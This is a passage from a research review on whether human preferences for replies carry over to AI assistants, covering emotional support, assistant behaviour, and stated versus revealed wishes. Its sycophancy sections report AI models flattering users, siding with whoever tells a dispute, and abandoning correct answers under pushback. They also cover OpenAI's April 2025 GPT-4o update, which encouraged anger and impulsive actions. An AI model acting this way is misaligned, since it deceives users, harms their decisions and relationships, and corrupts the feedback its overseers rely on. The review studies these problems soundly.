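Participants also thought that *more* effort had gone into the AI's replies than into the human ones. They may simply have taken length or polish as a sign of effort. But apparent effort counted for more when it came from a person. In the second study, each extra point of perceived effort went with 1.00 more points of perceived empathy for a human reply and 0.59 more for an AI reply. In the terms of the Bradley–Terry formula, the weight on effort had the same sign for both sources but was smaller for AI. (These are associations: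 a reply that seems more empathic may also look like more work.)

One limitation of Wenger and colleagues' design is that people rated only replies from a source they had just chosen, so they rated AI replies only when they wanted to hear from an AI.

### Getting the partner you didn't choose

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, separated what people chose from what they got. In two experiments, participants described a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then assigned them to one or the other largely at random and told them truthfully which it was. (The assignment was not perfectly random, because anyone who couldn't be paired with a person within three minutes went to the AI instead.)

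They talked by text for five minutes. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o in the first experiment and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the second, and it received the same instructions as the human listeners: to be supportive and empathetic. After exclusions, 944 people remained in four groups:

| | Talked to AI | Talked to a person |
|---|---|---|
| **Chose AI** | 358 | 258 |
| **Chose a person** | 171 | 157 |

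People who chose AI and got it were the most satisfied. On seven-point scales, they rated their satisfaction 1.22 points higher than people who chose AI but got a person, and 1.30 points higher than people who chose a person and got one. They also rated the empathy they experienced higher than those two groups did, by 0.72 and 0.78 points respectively.

People who wanted a person but got the AI generally did not rate it above the human partners, except on satisfaction, where their ratings were about half a point higher than those of either group that talked to a person. The paper's title is therefore a little too strong, but the AI's advantage did depend heavily on who received the support.

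People who had chosen the AI received it differently from people who hadn't, but the AI did not seem to behave differently towards the two groups. Shi and colleagues had a language model score the empathy in its messages and found no difference between the groups.

This may mean that getting your wish makes a conversation more pleasant, or that people who enjoy talking to an AI are the ones who choose it. The experiments randomly assigned whom people talked to but not what they wanted, so they can't fully separate the two explanations. But people who chose a person and got one were no happier than people who got a person against their wishes, which favours the second explanation. It is also possible that the human partners disappointed everyone, since they were untrained strangers who wrote about 15 words per message, compared with the AI's 57.

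People's beliefs beforehand also suggest that those who chose AI mainly wanted to avoid judgement, while those who chose a person wanted support. Those who chose AI thought it nearly as supportive as a person and much less judgemental (d = 1.17). Those who chose a person thought people far more supportive than AI (d = 1.40) and no more judgemental.

This makes the average person's response a poor guide for developers. Most people who bring a personal problem to an assistant have presumably chosen to, and will resemble the group that liked AI support. An experiment that assigns partners at random will understate how well these users receive AI support. Forum votes have a related problem, since many voters came to the forum to hear from other people.

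The share of people who choose AI depends on the alternative, too. Between 63% and 76% of participants chose it across Shi and colleagues' first three studies, the opposite of what Wenger and colleagues found. Shi and colleagues suggest that the prospect of a real conversation with a stranger, instead of a single reply, made people more worried about judgement. When they asked a different group about "a human" without specifying a stranger, 82% were willing to talk to a person about personal issues and only 25% to a chatbot. (People could choose both.)

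### How a conversation changes the next choice

After the five-minute conversation, Shi and colleagues asked people whom they would like to talk to about their next significant emotional experience. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The difference appeared whether people had originally chosen an AI or a person.

The group sizes suggest that most of the movement was away from AI, although Shi and colleagues present this as a shift towards it. About 68% of the people who talked to the AI had chosen AI beforehand, so the net rise in that group was only about two percentage points. In the group that talked to a person, the share choosing AI fell from about 62% to 46%. People in that group found their human partner much less judgemental than they had feared (d = 1.02). Those who talked to the AI found it more supportive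 than they had expected (d = 0.91).

A choice made right after a conversation may not last. Shi and colleagues therefore ran a longer study with OpenAI, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. At the start and end, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues.

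| Conversation topic | Chose AI: start → end | Chose a person: start → end |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

People's preferences changed when they had personal conversations with ChatGPT, and also when they could talk about whatever they liked, which is closest to ordinary use. A month of non-personal conversation barely changed their preferences, so using ChatGPT was not enough by itself.

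One weakness of the study is that the personal group was already more willing to talk to AI at the start than the non-personal group (31.6% against 20.2%), a gap that chance would rarely produce between groups of this size. Dropout may explain the gap, since the researchers enrolled 2,539 people and analysed 981. People who disliked discussing their private lives with a chatbot may have left the personal group, so those who stayed may have been unusually easy to persuade. Shi and colleagues adjusted for initial preferences and still found a difference between the groups, but this adjustment can't correct for the loss of people who would have reacted badly.

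The results also rest on what people said they would choose, since Shi and colleagues did not track whom participants turned to afterwards. The direction of the change still bears on Heyselaar's novelty argument, under which people's social responses to a machine should fade as they get used to it. Over these four weeks, however, people who talked to ChatGPT about personal matters became more willing to do so again.

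### A moving target for transfer

Shi and colleagues' results make it doubtful that people have settled preferences about what they want from an assistant, at least for emotional support. This makes it harder to say whether forum preferences predict what they want. In the invented example, reply P is warmer and reply Q is more accurate. A new user who puts a weight of 0.3 on warmth has a 40% chance of preferring P. If a month of personal conversations raised that weight to 0.6, the chance would rise to 55%. Forum data that favored P would then predict the user's more likely choice wrongly in the first week and correctly in the fourth, even though the forum votes had not changed.

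Shi and colleagues measured whom people wanted to talk to, not which replies they liked, so extending their findings to replies is an inference. But the two preferences are probably connected. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, people with more positive attitudes to AI showed a smaller label penalty, as USC Marshall reports. If good experiences improve those attitudes, regular users may come to accept sympathy from an assistant, even if they would have discounted it as newcomers.

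It isn't obvious which preference a developer should aim for. The later one is better informed in one respect, since people had underestimated how supportive the AI would be, but the assistant also partly produced it. In the 28-day study, each additional standard deviation of validation of people's feelings in their ChatGPT conversations was associated with about twice the odds of choosing AI at the end. More expressions of empathy from ChatGPT were associated with lower odds of choosing a person. Shi and colleagues did not vary these behaviours experimentally, so people who already leaned towards AI may have drawn more of them out. If the behaviours do cause the shift, an assistant trained to validate people's feelings will gradually acquire users who prefer validation from an assistant, and their ratings will seem to confirm that the training was right.

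A test of transfer could capture changes in how people feel about AI by showing the same preference pairs, under both source labels, to newcomers and to people with months of experience, then testing the newcomers again later. A single measurement with whoever is available would miss these changes. If people kept preferring the same replies, the changes would matter much less for training.

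## Experiments on which assistant behaviour people choose

Like the 1990s studies, most experiments with language models vary the machine's behaviour but have no human partner for comparison. We usually have to compare their results with separate research on people, so we learn more about which behaviour people prefer than about how strongly they prefer it.

### Opinions and personalities like one's own

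People tend to like others who resemble them, which psychologists call the similarity-attraction effect. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) cite meta-analyses that found the effect for attitudes and personal traits, and test whether it holds for an AI assistant.

The 1,000 participants, a representative UK sample, took an extroversion test and gave their opinion on one of five topics, such as space exploration or taxes on the rich. They then discussed the topic for three to five minutes with a version of GPT-5. The researchers had instructed it to argue for or against the proposal and to act like an extrovert or an introvert, choosing both at random.

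People found the assistant more competent, trustworthy, warm and satisfying when it shared their opinion. Support for a proposal correlated with trust in the assistant at 0.29 when the assistant argued for the proposal and at −0.24 when it argued against it. Average satisfaction with the two versions was nearly the same (3.43 and 3.54 out of 5), because for each version, the people who agreed with it were more satisfied.

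The people in this experiment cared whether an opinion matched their own, which is a problem for training reward models on pooled forum votes. When a comment takes a side, its score partly reflects how many voters were already on that side, so a reward model trained on such scores can learn which opinion is popular on the forum.

Matching personalities had a much smaller effect than matching opinions, and the effect was negative. Introverts rated the introverted assistant as less competent, trustworthy and satisfying than extroverts did. Introverts and extroverts rated the extroverted assistant about the same. When Eder and colleagues analysed both kinds of match together, the standardised coefficient for trust was 0.22 for matching opinions and −0.07 for matching personalities.

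One explanation they offer is that introverts struggle to keep a conversation going when the assistant also holds back. But in that case introverts should have taken fewer turns with the introverted assistant than extroverts did, and the experiment found no significant pattern of that kind. Another possibility is that people have simply got used to outgoing assistants. Either way, the result differs from the 1995 experiment by Nass and colleagues, in which people preferred a computer whose personality resembled theirs. (That experiment varied dominance, which is related to extroversion but isn't the same trait.)

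So people prefer assistants that share their opinions, as they do with other people, but their preference for a similar personality does not seem to carry over. We can't compare the strength of either preference between assistants and people, because nobody in the experiment talked to a human partner.

Participants also judged the assistant more persuasive when it agreed with them, but they changed their minds more after talking to one that disagreed. Only 3% had started at the end of the opinion scale, so a lack of room to move explains little of this difference. A developer who wanted an assistant that gives people new reasons to think about would choose the wrong one by relying on persuasiveness ratings.

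### Choosing an assistant that agrees

Eder and colleagues' assistant kept its assigned opinion whatever the user thought. A sycophantic assistant instead agrees with users or flatters them. There are good reasons to expect people to like this from a machine, because they generally like it when other people agree with them, and Fogg and Nass's participants enjoyed a computer's praise even when they knew it was empty.

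The most direct test of choice comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They asked 500 people to describe a personal situation they wanted advice on, then had each person chat briefly with three versions of GPT-4o:

- The **sycophantic** version agreed with the user's views and supported them.
- The **neutral** version offered several perspectives without taking a side.
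- The **challenging** version questioned the user's views and gave counterarguments.

Participants tried the three versions in random order, labelled only as Models A, B and C. When asked which one they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version, compared with the third expected by chance. The reported test statistic implies that about 25% and 20% chose the other two.

The Bradley–Terry formula extends to three options if each option's share is proportional to exp(score). On that assumption, participants would choose the sycophantic version over either rival alone about 70% of the time. A developer who acted on this clear preference would still be overriding the choice of nearly half the participants.

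People who chose the sycophantic version seem to have done so because of how the conversation felt. They were especially likely to say it understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging version to say it was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than anyone else to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging version more often said its advice was the most objective.

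This is surprising given what people say they want. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' studies, 228 people rated how important different kinds of support would be when they discussed a personal situation with either someone close to them or an AI. They wanted much more understanding and care (d = 0.77) and more validation (d = 0.64) from the person, but the ratings for practical advice did not differ significantly. But when another 391 people talked to an AI, they rated the sycophantic version higher than the neutral one for understanding and care (by 0.54) and validation (by 0.73), and about the same for practical advice.

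So people may care less about emotional support from an assistant than from friends and relatives, and still choose the assistant that provides more of it, because even a weaker preference can decide between otherwise similar options. But people may also want much less emotional support from a stranger on a forum than from friends and relatives.

Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those assigned to an AI had 12 conversations with it about personal matters. People with the sycophantic version felt more understood by it over time, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations. By the end they were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. But they were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who had talked to the neutral version (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The effect is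 small (d = 0.20), and the researchers had registered the measure as exploratory. Still, it suggests that the replies people prefer in the moment can make their lives outside the conversation somewhat worse.

### When more agreement stops helping

Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic assistant with two alternatives, neither of which was much like an ordinary assistant. To make the neutral one, they had a language model remove any remaining affirming language in a second pass. Their results show that people prefer a lot of agreement to almost none, but can't show whether people want more of it than assistants already provide.

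Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of an assistant, all based on GPT-5.4-mini. One kept the model's default behaviour, an "objective" version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, and the other two were mildly and strongly sycophantic. In one study, 200 people each used one version to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard.

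The table combines their ratings with results from separate automated tests. "Validated the user" is the share of replies that affirmed the user in tests on social situations. "Correct after pushback" is the share of factual questions the model still answered correctly after a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. The last two columns show how much higher each version was rated than the objective one, on five-point scales.

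| Version | Validated the user | Correct after pushback | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 50% | 82% | – | – |
| Default | 78% | 60% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 94% | 45% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 94% | 9% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People clearly disliked the objective version, but they did not rate either sycophantic version significantly above the default. Going from the default to strong sycophancy lowered accuracy under pressure by 51 percentage points and did not detectably increase approval.

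Participants didn't see those factual errors, so they weren't knowingly choosing a less accurate assistant. Naveed and Fain also point out that their instructions changed tone along with agreement. People may have objected to how the objective version disagreed with them. If so, a more tactful version could be just as accurate and more popular. With roughly 50 people per version, the study could also have missed a modest difference between the default and sycophantic versions.

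Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had a much larger sample and reached a similar conclusion. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how to invest money or how much of it to give away. For each one, they said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked to a chatbot first. The default chatbot was already biased towards the user, with 62% of the considerations it raised supporting the user's leaning. In a more sycophantic version, the share was 77%.

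If anything, people liked the more sycophantic version less. They rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot for a later decision. These differences are tiny, and the last is not statistically significant by the usual standard. But some participants did get the chatbot they asked for, which gave them a reason to answer honestly, and the results make it unlikely that people strongly want more agreement from it. By comparison, participants were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want a newer model, GPT-5.2, than GPT-4o.

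Together, the studies suggest that approval rises with agreement up to roughly the level of current assistants and then levels off. A weighted sum can't represent this, because it adds the same amount to the score for every extra unit of agreement. A neural reward model could learn the curve, but only if its training data included replies more agreeable than those of current assistants. If the data contain only blunt and moderately agreeable replies, the reward model will learn to score agreement highly, and reinforcement learning may then push the assistant well past the point where approval levels off.

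(Conlon and Schwardmann's results also complicate the usual worry about sycophancy. Talking to the default chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82% of the experts they surveyed had predicted the reverse. The more sycophantic version removed most of this effect but did not push people further apart than if they had decided alone.)

### Agreement that people see through

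The kind of agreement matters as well as the amount. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun, 2025) separated complimenting the user from moving towards the user's opinion, which usually go together. In an experiment with 224 people, an assistant that did both seemed less authentic and lost trust, while one that moved towards the user's opinion in a neutral tone seemed more authentic and gained trust.

Flattery from an assistant, like flattery between people, seems to lose its effect when the motive is obvious. An assistant that compliments the user and then changes its mind looks like it is trying to please, while one that changes its mind without the compliment can seem open-minded. The second is probably worse for the user, because nothing prompts them to be suspicious.

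*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) draws a similar distinction. It used four studies to develop a questionnaire for measuring sycophancy, and found that people viewed excited sycophancy positively but not obsequious sycophancy. It also found a link between sycophancy and perceived empathy, so training an assistant to seem more understanding may accidentally make it more sycophantic.

People are also less tolerant of an assistant that agrees with them when they have the facts wrong. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), 100 people worked on a task with an assistant. Those whose assistant went along with false beliefs relied on it only 58% of the time and trusted it less by the end, while trust rose in the comparison group. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes some users who responded to flattery by no longer having conversations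 with ChatGPT and using it only for practical tasks.

These findings are compatible with Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, in which 54.6% of participants chose the sycophantic version. Those participants were discussing their own lives, so there was no answer to check and no obvious point at which the assistant could be shown to be wrong.

### Judging a stranger and being judged

Forum votes and users' preferences also differ most clearly over personal conflicts. On the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, and other users comment and vote. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 posts in which forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and asked 11 language models for a verdict. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

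In one case reported by The Decoder, someone left their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top-voted comment said the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

The human figure to compare with 51% is 0%, but only because the researchers chose posts on which the forum had ruled against the author. A model that made random mistakes would also look lenient on such posts. Naveed and Fain avoided this problem by using 1,591 disputes, each told in two versions, one from each side. Their default assistant told both sides that they were not at fault in about 25% of disputes, and the strongly sycophantic version did so in 63%. The two verdicts can't both follow from the same judgement of the dispute, so in those cases the assistant was probably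 siding with whoever was speaking.

Forum readers are judging a stranger. They lose nothing by calling the poster selfish, and they may sympathise with the flatmate or sister-in-law who isn't there to reply. An assistant's user is the one being judged, and may strongly dislike the verdict that wins votes from forum readers.

To test this, Cheng and colleagues asked 801 people in one experiment to imagine that they had written one of four posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. Participants then read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title, the critical reply used the arguments of the human comment that had condemned the post's writer, rewritten in GPT-4o's style. Half of the participants believed a person had written the reply, and half believed an AI had. The differences below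 are on scales of about seven points.

| What people rated | Gain from approving of the user | Gain from the human label |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Trust in the writer's ability | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Trust in the writer's integrity | 0.68 | 1.09 |

The preference does not carry over here. People preferred a different reply when the arguments favoured on the forum were criticising them.

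But the reversal seems to have little to do with whether the adviser is an AI. Cheng and colleagues report that people preferred approval and, separately, preferred responses labelled as human, and they mention no interaction between the two for these ratings. Judging by the width of their intervals, the experiment could have missed a difference of about half a point between the labels in how strongly people preferred approval. Even so, the result suggests that people want approval from a human adviser about as much as from an AI one. That preference carries over to AI assistants, and the forum and the chat window differ in whose preferences are recorded.

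In a companion experiment with 804 people, making the reply sound warmer and more human had almost no effect on these ratings.

Real conversations showed the same pattern, with smaller differences. Another 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. Those who got approval rated the AI's replies 0.46 points higher and their likelihood of using it again 0.61 points higher. They were also more convinced that they had been right (by 1.03 points) and less willing to apologise or make amends (by 0.49). The disapproving AI had instructions to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, yet people rated it only about half a point lower, which suggests that many will tolerate being told they are wrong.

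The approving replies mentioned the other person in the dispute less often. The main value of the forum's votes may be that readers can take the side of someone who isn't present, whereas only the user rates a private conversation. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) lists the presence of observers among the differences between human and AI sycophancy. Colleagues may notice someone who flatters the boss in a meeting, but nobody else sees what an assistant tells its user.

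### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

If forum votes come from the wrong people, a developer might prefer to learn from the votes of the assistant's own users, but this can go wrong too. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

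OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals at once, such as whether a reply is correct and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

That can happen without anyone deciding to reward flattery. For example, suppose an honest reply scores 3 on the primary signal and 1 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering reply scores 2 on the primary signal and 3 on the thumbs signal.

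| Weights (primary, thumbs) | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

The scores on each signal are the same in both rows. Only the weights differ, and the flattering reply now wins.

OpenAI's checks before release relied partly on the same kind of evidence. The company gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their side-by-side choices and how much they used it. The results were good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at this stage and released the update because users seemed to like it. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first statement, which blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

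This is a single case, and OpenAI did not publish the figures. The update combined several changes, including changes to memory and fresher data, so the thumbs signal may not have been the main cause. Users in the trial may also have liked the update for reasons unrelated to flattery. That would help to reconcile the episode with the findings of Naveed and Fain and of Conlon and Schwardmann that people did not prefer a more sycophantic assistant to the default.

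Still, the episode shows that collecting votes from the right people in the right setting isn't enough. ChatGPT users who press thumbs-up are talking to an assistant about their own problems, so their votes don't have to carry over from a forum to an assistant. But they are also the people being flattered, and their votes record how a reply seemed at the time.

### Being asked questions

In *It Doesn't Hurt to Ask*, Huang, Yeomans and colleagues (2017) found that people can get strangers to like them more by asking questions in live conversation, particularly follow-up questions. In one experiment, pairs of strangers got to know each other by typing messages for 15 minutes. The researchers had secretly told one member of each pair to ask either at least nine questions or at most four. The partners of those who asked many questions liked them more, by a little under 0.4 standard deviations.

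The researchers also looked at speed dating, where people who asked more follow-up questions got more second dates. In *Question Asking as a Dyadic Behavior*, Kluger and Malloy reanalysed the data and reached different conclusions, but Huang's group replied that the reanalysis contained serious mistakes. The experiments are stronger evidence than the speed-dating data, since speed daters may ask more questions of people who already seem interested. *Correction to "It doesn't hurt to ask"* reports that an independent audit of the whole paper by Huang's group found minor reporting errors and left its conclusions unchanged.

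Whether this carries over to an assistant depends on why people like being asked questions. One reason is that a question invites them to talk about themselves. People whose partner asked more questions wrote more, and this accounted for part of the extra liking. The same could happen with a machine, since Zhou and colleagues' meta-analysis found that people disclose about as much to a machine as to a person. Another reason is that a follow-up question suggests the other person is listening and interested. If people doubt that an assistant can be interested, they may value its questions less, as they did its expressions of concern in Rubin and colleagues' experiments.

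Most of an assistant's questions also have a different purpose, which is to get the task right. When it asks which version of a form someone has, the user has to do some work before getting an answer. People who enjoy being asked questions on a date may resent them when they are in a hurry and want help from an assistant. A good clarifying question might raise satisfaction by improving the answer, but people would then be responding to the more accurate answer rather than to being asked.

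Conlon and Schwardmann provide a little evidence on assistants. They found no correlation between the number of questions their chatbot asked and how far it drew people away from their initial leanings. This result concerns the chatbot's influence on decisions and doesn't show whether people enjoyed being asked. A proper test would vary both the number of questions and the source label, and would separate questions about the person from questions about the task.

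Forum votes may be a particularly poor guide here. When Huang's group showed transcripts of the conversations to outsiders, the outsiders did not like people who asked more questions any better. They slightly preferred people who had been asked more questions, perhaps because those people had revealed more about themselves. Forum voters are in much the same position. A comment that only asks the poster for more detail gives voters nothing to enjoy or use, so a reward model trained on their votes could learn to give low scores to questions that the poster would have been glad to answer.

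## What people say they want from people and from machines

An experiment can only test the behaviour a researcher thought to vary. Interviews and surveys let people name what matters to them, and let researchers ask the same person about both human and machine partners. But people may not know what they will like, and it isn't always clear which machine or which human they have in mind when they answer.

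### The same qualities with different meanings

Clark, Doyle and colleagues (2019), in *What Makes a Good Conversation?*, interviewed 17 students and staff at one university for about 40 minutes each. The interviewers first asked about conversations with friends, acquaintances and strangers, and wrote down the qualities each person valued. They then asked about talking to machines and went through the same list again. People gave each quality a different meaning when they applied it to a machine:

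| Quality | In a person | In a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Common ground | Experiences and interests that both people build on | Remembering the user's tastes |
| Trust | Being safe to confide in | Security and privacy |
| Listening | Paying attention and being interested | Recognising speech the first time |
| Humour | Part of what makes a conversation good | A novelty |

A questionnaire that only asked how much trust matters could easily have missed this, since people may rate trust highly for both human and machine partners. The interviewees mostly saw machines as tools. One said they would be "quite upset" to have common ground with a computer, and another said it would be odd to have a friend you could order around.

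The interviews predate current chatbots. About three quarters of the participants had used a voice assistant such as Siri or Alexa, many of them only rarely, and those assistants mostly handled one short command at a time. Clark and colleagues accept that people might have answered differently if they had used a machine that could hold a conversation.

In the interviews, people also described talk with strangers and casual acquaintances as fairly superficial and practical, much like talk with machines. Most people on a forum are strangers to one another, so the gap between forum commenters and machines may be smaller than the gap the interviews showed between friends and machines.

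### What users of current chatbots hope for

*Design and Evaluation of Generative Agent-based Platform for Human-Assistant Interaction Research* (2025) reran Clark and colleagues' study with language models simulating the participants, and again found that efficiency and reliability mattered most for machines. But the models may simply have repeated what people have written about machines.

For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 70 languages in December 2025, and Claude then sorted their answers. When asked what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, most people described something practical. The largest group (19%) wanted to do better work. Another 14% wanted personal growth or wellbeing, including the roughly 3% of all interviewees who wanted support with their mental health. Fewer than 1% wanted a romantic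 connection.

Emotional support looks more common by other measures. About 6% said it was how AI had already helped them towards their hopes, and 16% mentioned it as a benefit somewhere in the interview. One of Clark and colleagues' interviewees had dismissed the idea of telling a chatbot why your morning had gone badly, but in 2025 a user in Argentina described talking to an AI at three in the morning while waiting for medication to take effect.

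People still seem to want mainly practical help from machines, but a minority now uses them for things that the 2019 interviewees thought only people could do. Anthropic reports that users who valued AI for support, learning or thinking through problems often mentioned its patience, constant availability and lack of judgement. Lack of judgement also mattered to the people in Shi and colleagues' experiments who chose to talk to an AI. These are mostly qualities of the conversation partner rather than of any particular reply, so we can learn little about them from forum votes.

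The participants were active users who had already found Claude worth using, and they were talking to the company's own product, so they may have been more positive about AI than people in general. Their answers were also more about what AI should do for them than about how it should talk.

### Disagreement about human-like assistants

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked about manner more directly in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023, they had 1,500 people from 75 countries write a few sentences telling an AI how to behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* sorts these answers by the values they mention. Truthfulness was the most common, appearing in 49% of answers, followed by friendliness and care (23%), usefulness (22%) and politeness (22%).

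About 15% of people brought up whether an AI should seem human. Of those, 57% wanted it to, 33% did not, and the rest had mixed feelings. Some of those in favour disliked robotic replies. Others wanted sympathy even though they knew it wasn't real, and one wrote that "a false compassion would go a long way". Those against it wanted distance from the AI, found human-like behaviour creepy or worried that it would replace human relationships. A developer who averaged these wishes would get a moderately human-like assistant that might suit neither group.

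The percentages are approximate because sorting free text into categories requires judgement. Two people who sorted the same sample agreed only moderately (κ = 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and they interpreted some categories differently, including friendliness.

The answers also suggest that Clark and colleagues' sample may have made people seem more practical than they are. In an exploratory analysis, people with a graduate or professional degree were about 9 percentage points less likely than others to ask for friendliness or care, and 11 points less likely to ask for politeness. Clark and colleagues' sample was 17 people from a university, most of them comfortable with technology, who may want less warmth from a machine than the general public does.

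### Wishes that change with the task

In *Understanding Communication Preferences of Information Workers in Engagement with Text-Based Conversational Agents*, Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues (2024) let 327 workers at one large technology company in the United States adjust a chatbot's manner. For each of seven tasks, participants chatted with a version of GPT-4o and changed how it replied by moving sliders that set five traits from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high).

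One trait was human-like tone, meaning wording that sounds like a particular person speaking. The researchers call this personification. The table shows the average settings for four of the traits.

| Trait | All tasks | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 2.70 | 3.41 (wellbeing) | 2.14 (coding) |
| Human-like tone | 2.68 | 3.08 (story writing) | 2.14 (coding) |
| Formality | 2.58 | 2.89 (customer service) | 2.10 (gaming) |
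| Humour | 2.14 | 2.67 (story writing) | 1.77 (customer service) |

The fifth trait, sociability, included follow-up questions and small talk. People wanted the most sociability for story writing and wellbeing, and less for coding, scheduling, customer service and finding information. For these latter tasks, they complained that extra questions and chat got in the way of the answer.

At level 3, the chatbot regularly said "I" and made general human-like observations, while at level 5 it told stories as if from its own life. The average preferred level of human-likeness for wellbeing was 2.91, so even when discussing stress, people typically wanted a chatbot that stopped well short of inventing experiences. Forum users often answer with stories from their own lives, and a model trained on their votes could learn to make up such stories.

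The averages don't show how strongly some participants objected. Twelve rejected empathy from a chatbot in every task, and one of them said, "I know it's not genuine". People in technical jobs also wanted a less human-like tone than people in business jobs (2.44 versus 2.83).

People who want a machine to be businesslike when they are coding and warm when they are upset probably want the same from other people. Few of us want jokes from a colleague who is fixing our code. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not ask anyone to set the sliders for a human partner, so their study can't confirm this. One participant said that a chatbot should talk like another human for tasks people usually do with other humans, such as improving their wellbeing.

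Clark and colleagues' interviewees may also have been thinking of long talks with friends when discussing people and of setting reminders when discussing machines. Some of the difference they described may therefore come from the task rather than the machine. If so, preferences would carry over better from a forum to an assistant when people use both for the same purpose.

However, the chatbots in the slider study could not solve anyone's actual problem. Someone with a broken program and a deadline might want even less small talk than these participants did.

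### Whether stated wishes match ratings

After the survey, PRISM's participants held about six conversations each, with up to four models answering their opening message. At the end of each conversation, they said how much seven qualities had mattered in choosing their favourite answer. Chen and colleagues report these averages, on scales that run to 100:

| Quality | Importance in general | Importance in choosing a reply |
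|---|---|---|
| Helpful and relevant | 90 | 83 |
| Factual | 89 | 79 |
| Well written | 87 | 83 |
| Safe | 81 | 72 |
| Covers several viewpoints | 76 | 66 |
| Creative | 70 | 62 |
| Reflects my values | 54 | 67 |

Only the last quality mattered more in the choice than in the survey. People may underestimate how much they like a reply that shares their outlook, which would fit Eder and colleagues' finding that people preferred an assistant that shared their opinion. But participants could mark a quality as not applicable, and about 60% of the conversations were deliberately about values or controversial topics. Both would raise the figure for the choice.

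The rankings look similar on average, but Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the qualities a person stressed in the survey and the reasons the same person gave later. They suggest several explanations. People may struggle to describe their preferences in general terms, or may say what they think the researchers want to hear. Someone who cares about safety may have found none of the replies safe, or may never have raised a topic where safety mattered. People also sometimes enjoy a reply they wouldn't generally want.

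The first explanation fits Chen and colleagues' finding that people's priorities matched the qualities they rewarded but not the wording they rewarded. One reason for the mismatch is that people infer qualities from features they don't mention. For example, they tended to perceive longer replies as more factual, so people who ask for facts may partly be rewarding length.

Specific complaints were more informative. About 7% of participants asked for shorter replies at least once in their written feedback, and 24% asked for longer ones. Those who had asked for shorter replies in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. But the difference was modest. For someone one standard deviation further towards asking for brevity, each standard deviation of length still added about 4.8 points, compared with the average of 5.6. (Kirk and colleagues had told the models to stay within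 50 words, so these ratings can't show whether people enjoy very long replies.)

Personal information also did little to predict choices. The most useful kind improved predictions of a person's preferred reply by 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from a better model of everyone's combined ratings. *PRISM-X* (2026) brought back 530 of the participants two years later. Chen and colleagues summarise it as finding that training a model on one person's preferences gave only marginal gains over training it on everyone's. This gives some support for using pooled data such as forum votes, if the voters were judging the right kind of reply.

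There is less evidence that people ask for truth and then pick answers with more errors. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* bases this finding on two cases in a sample of 50 conversations. Those users may have wanted the truth but not noticed the errors.

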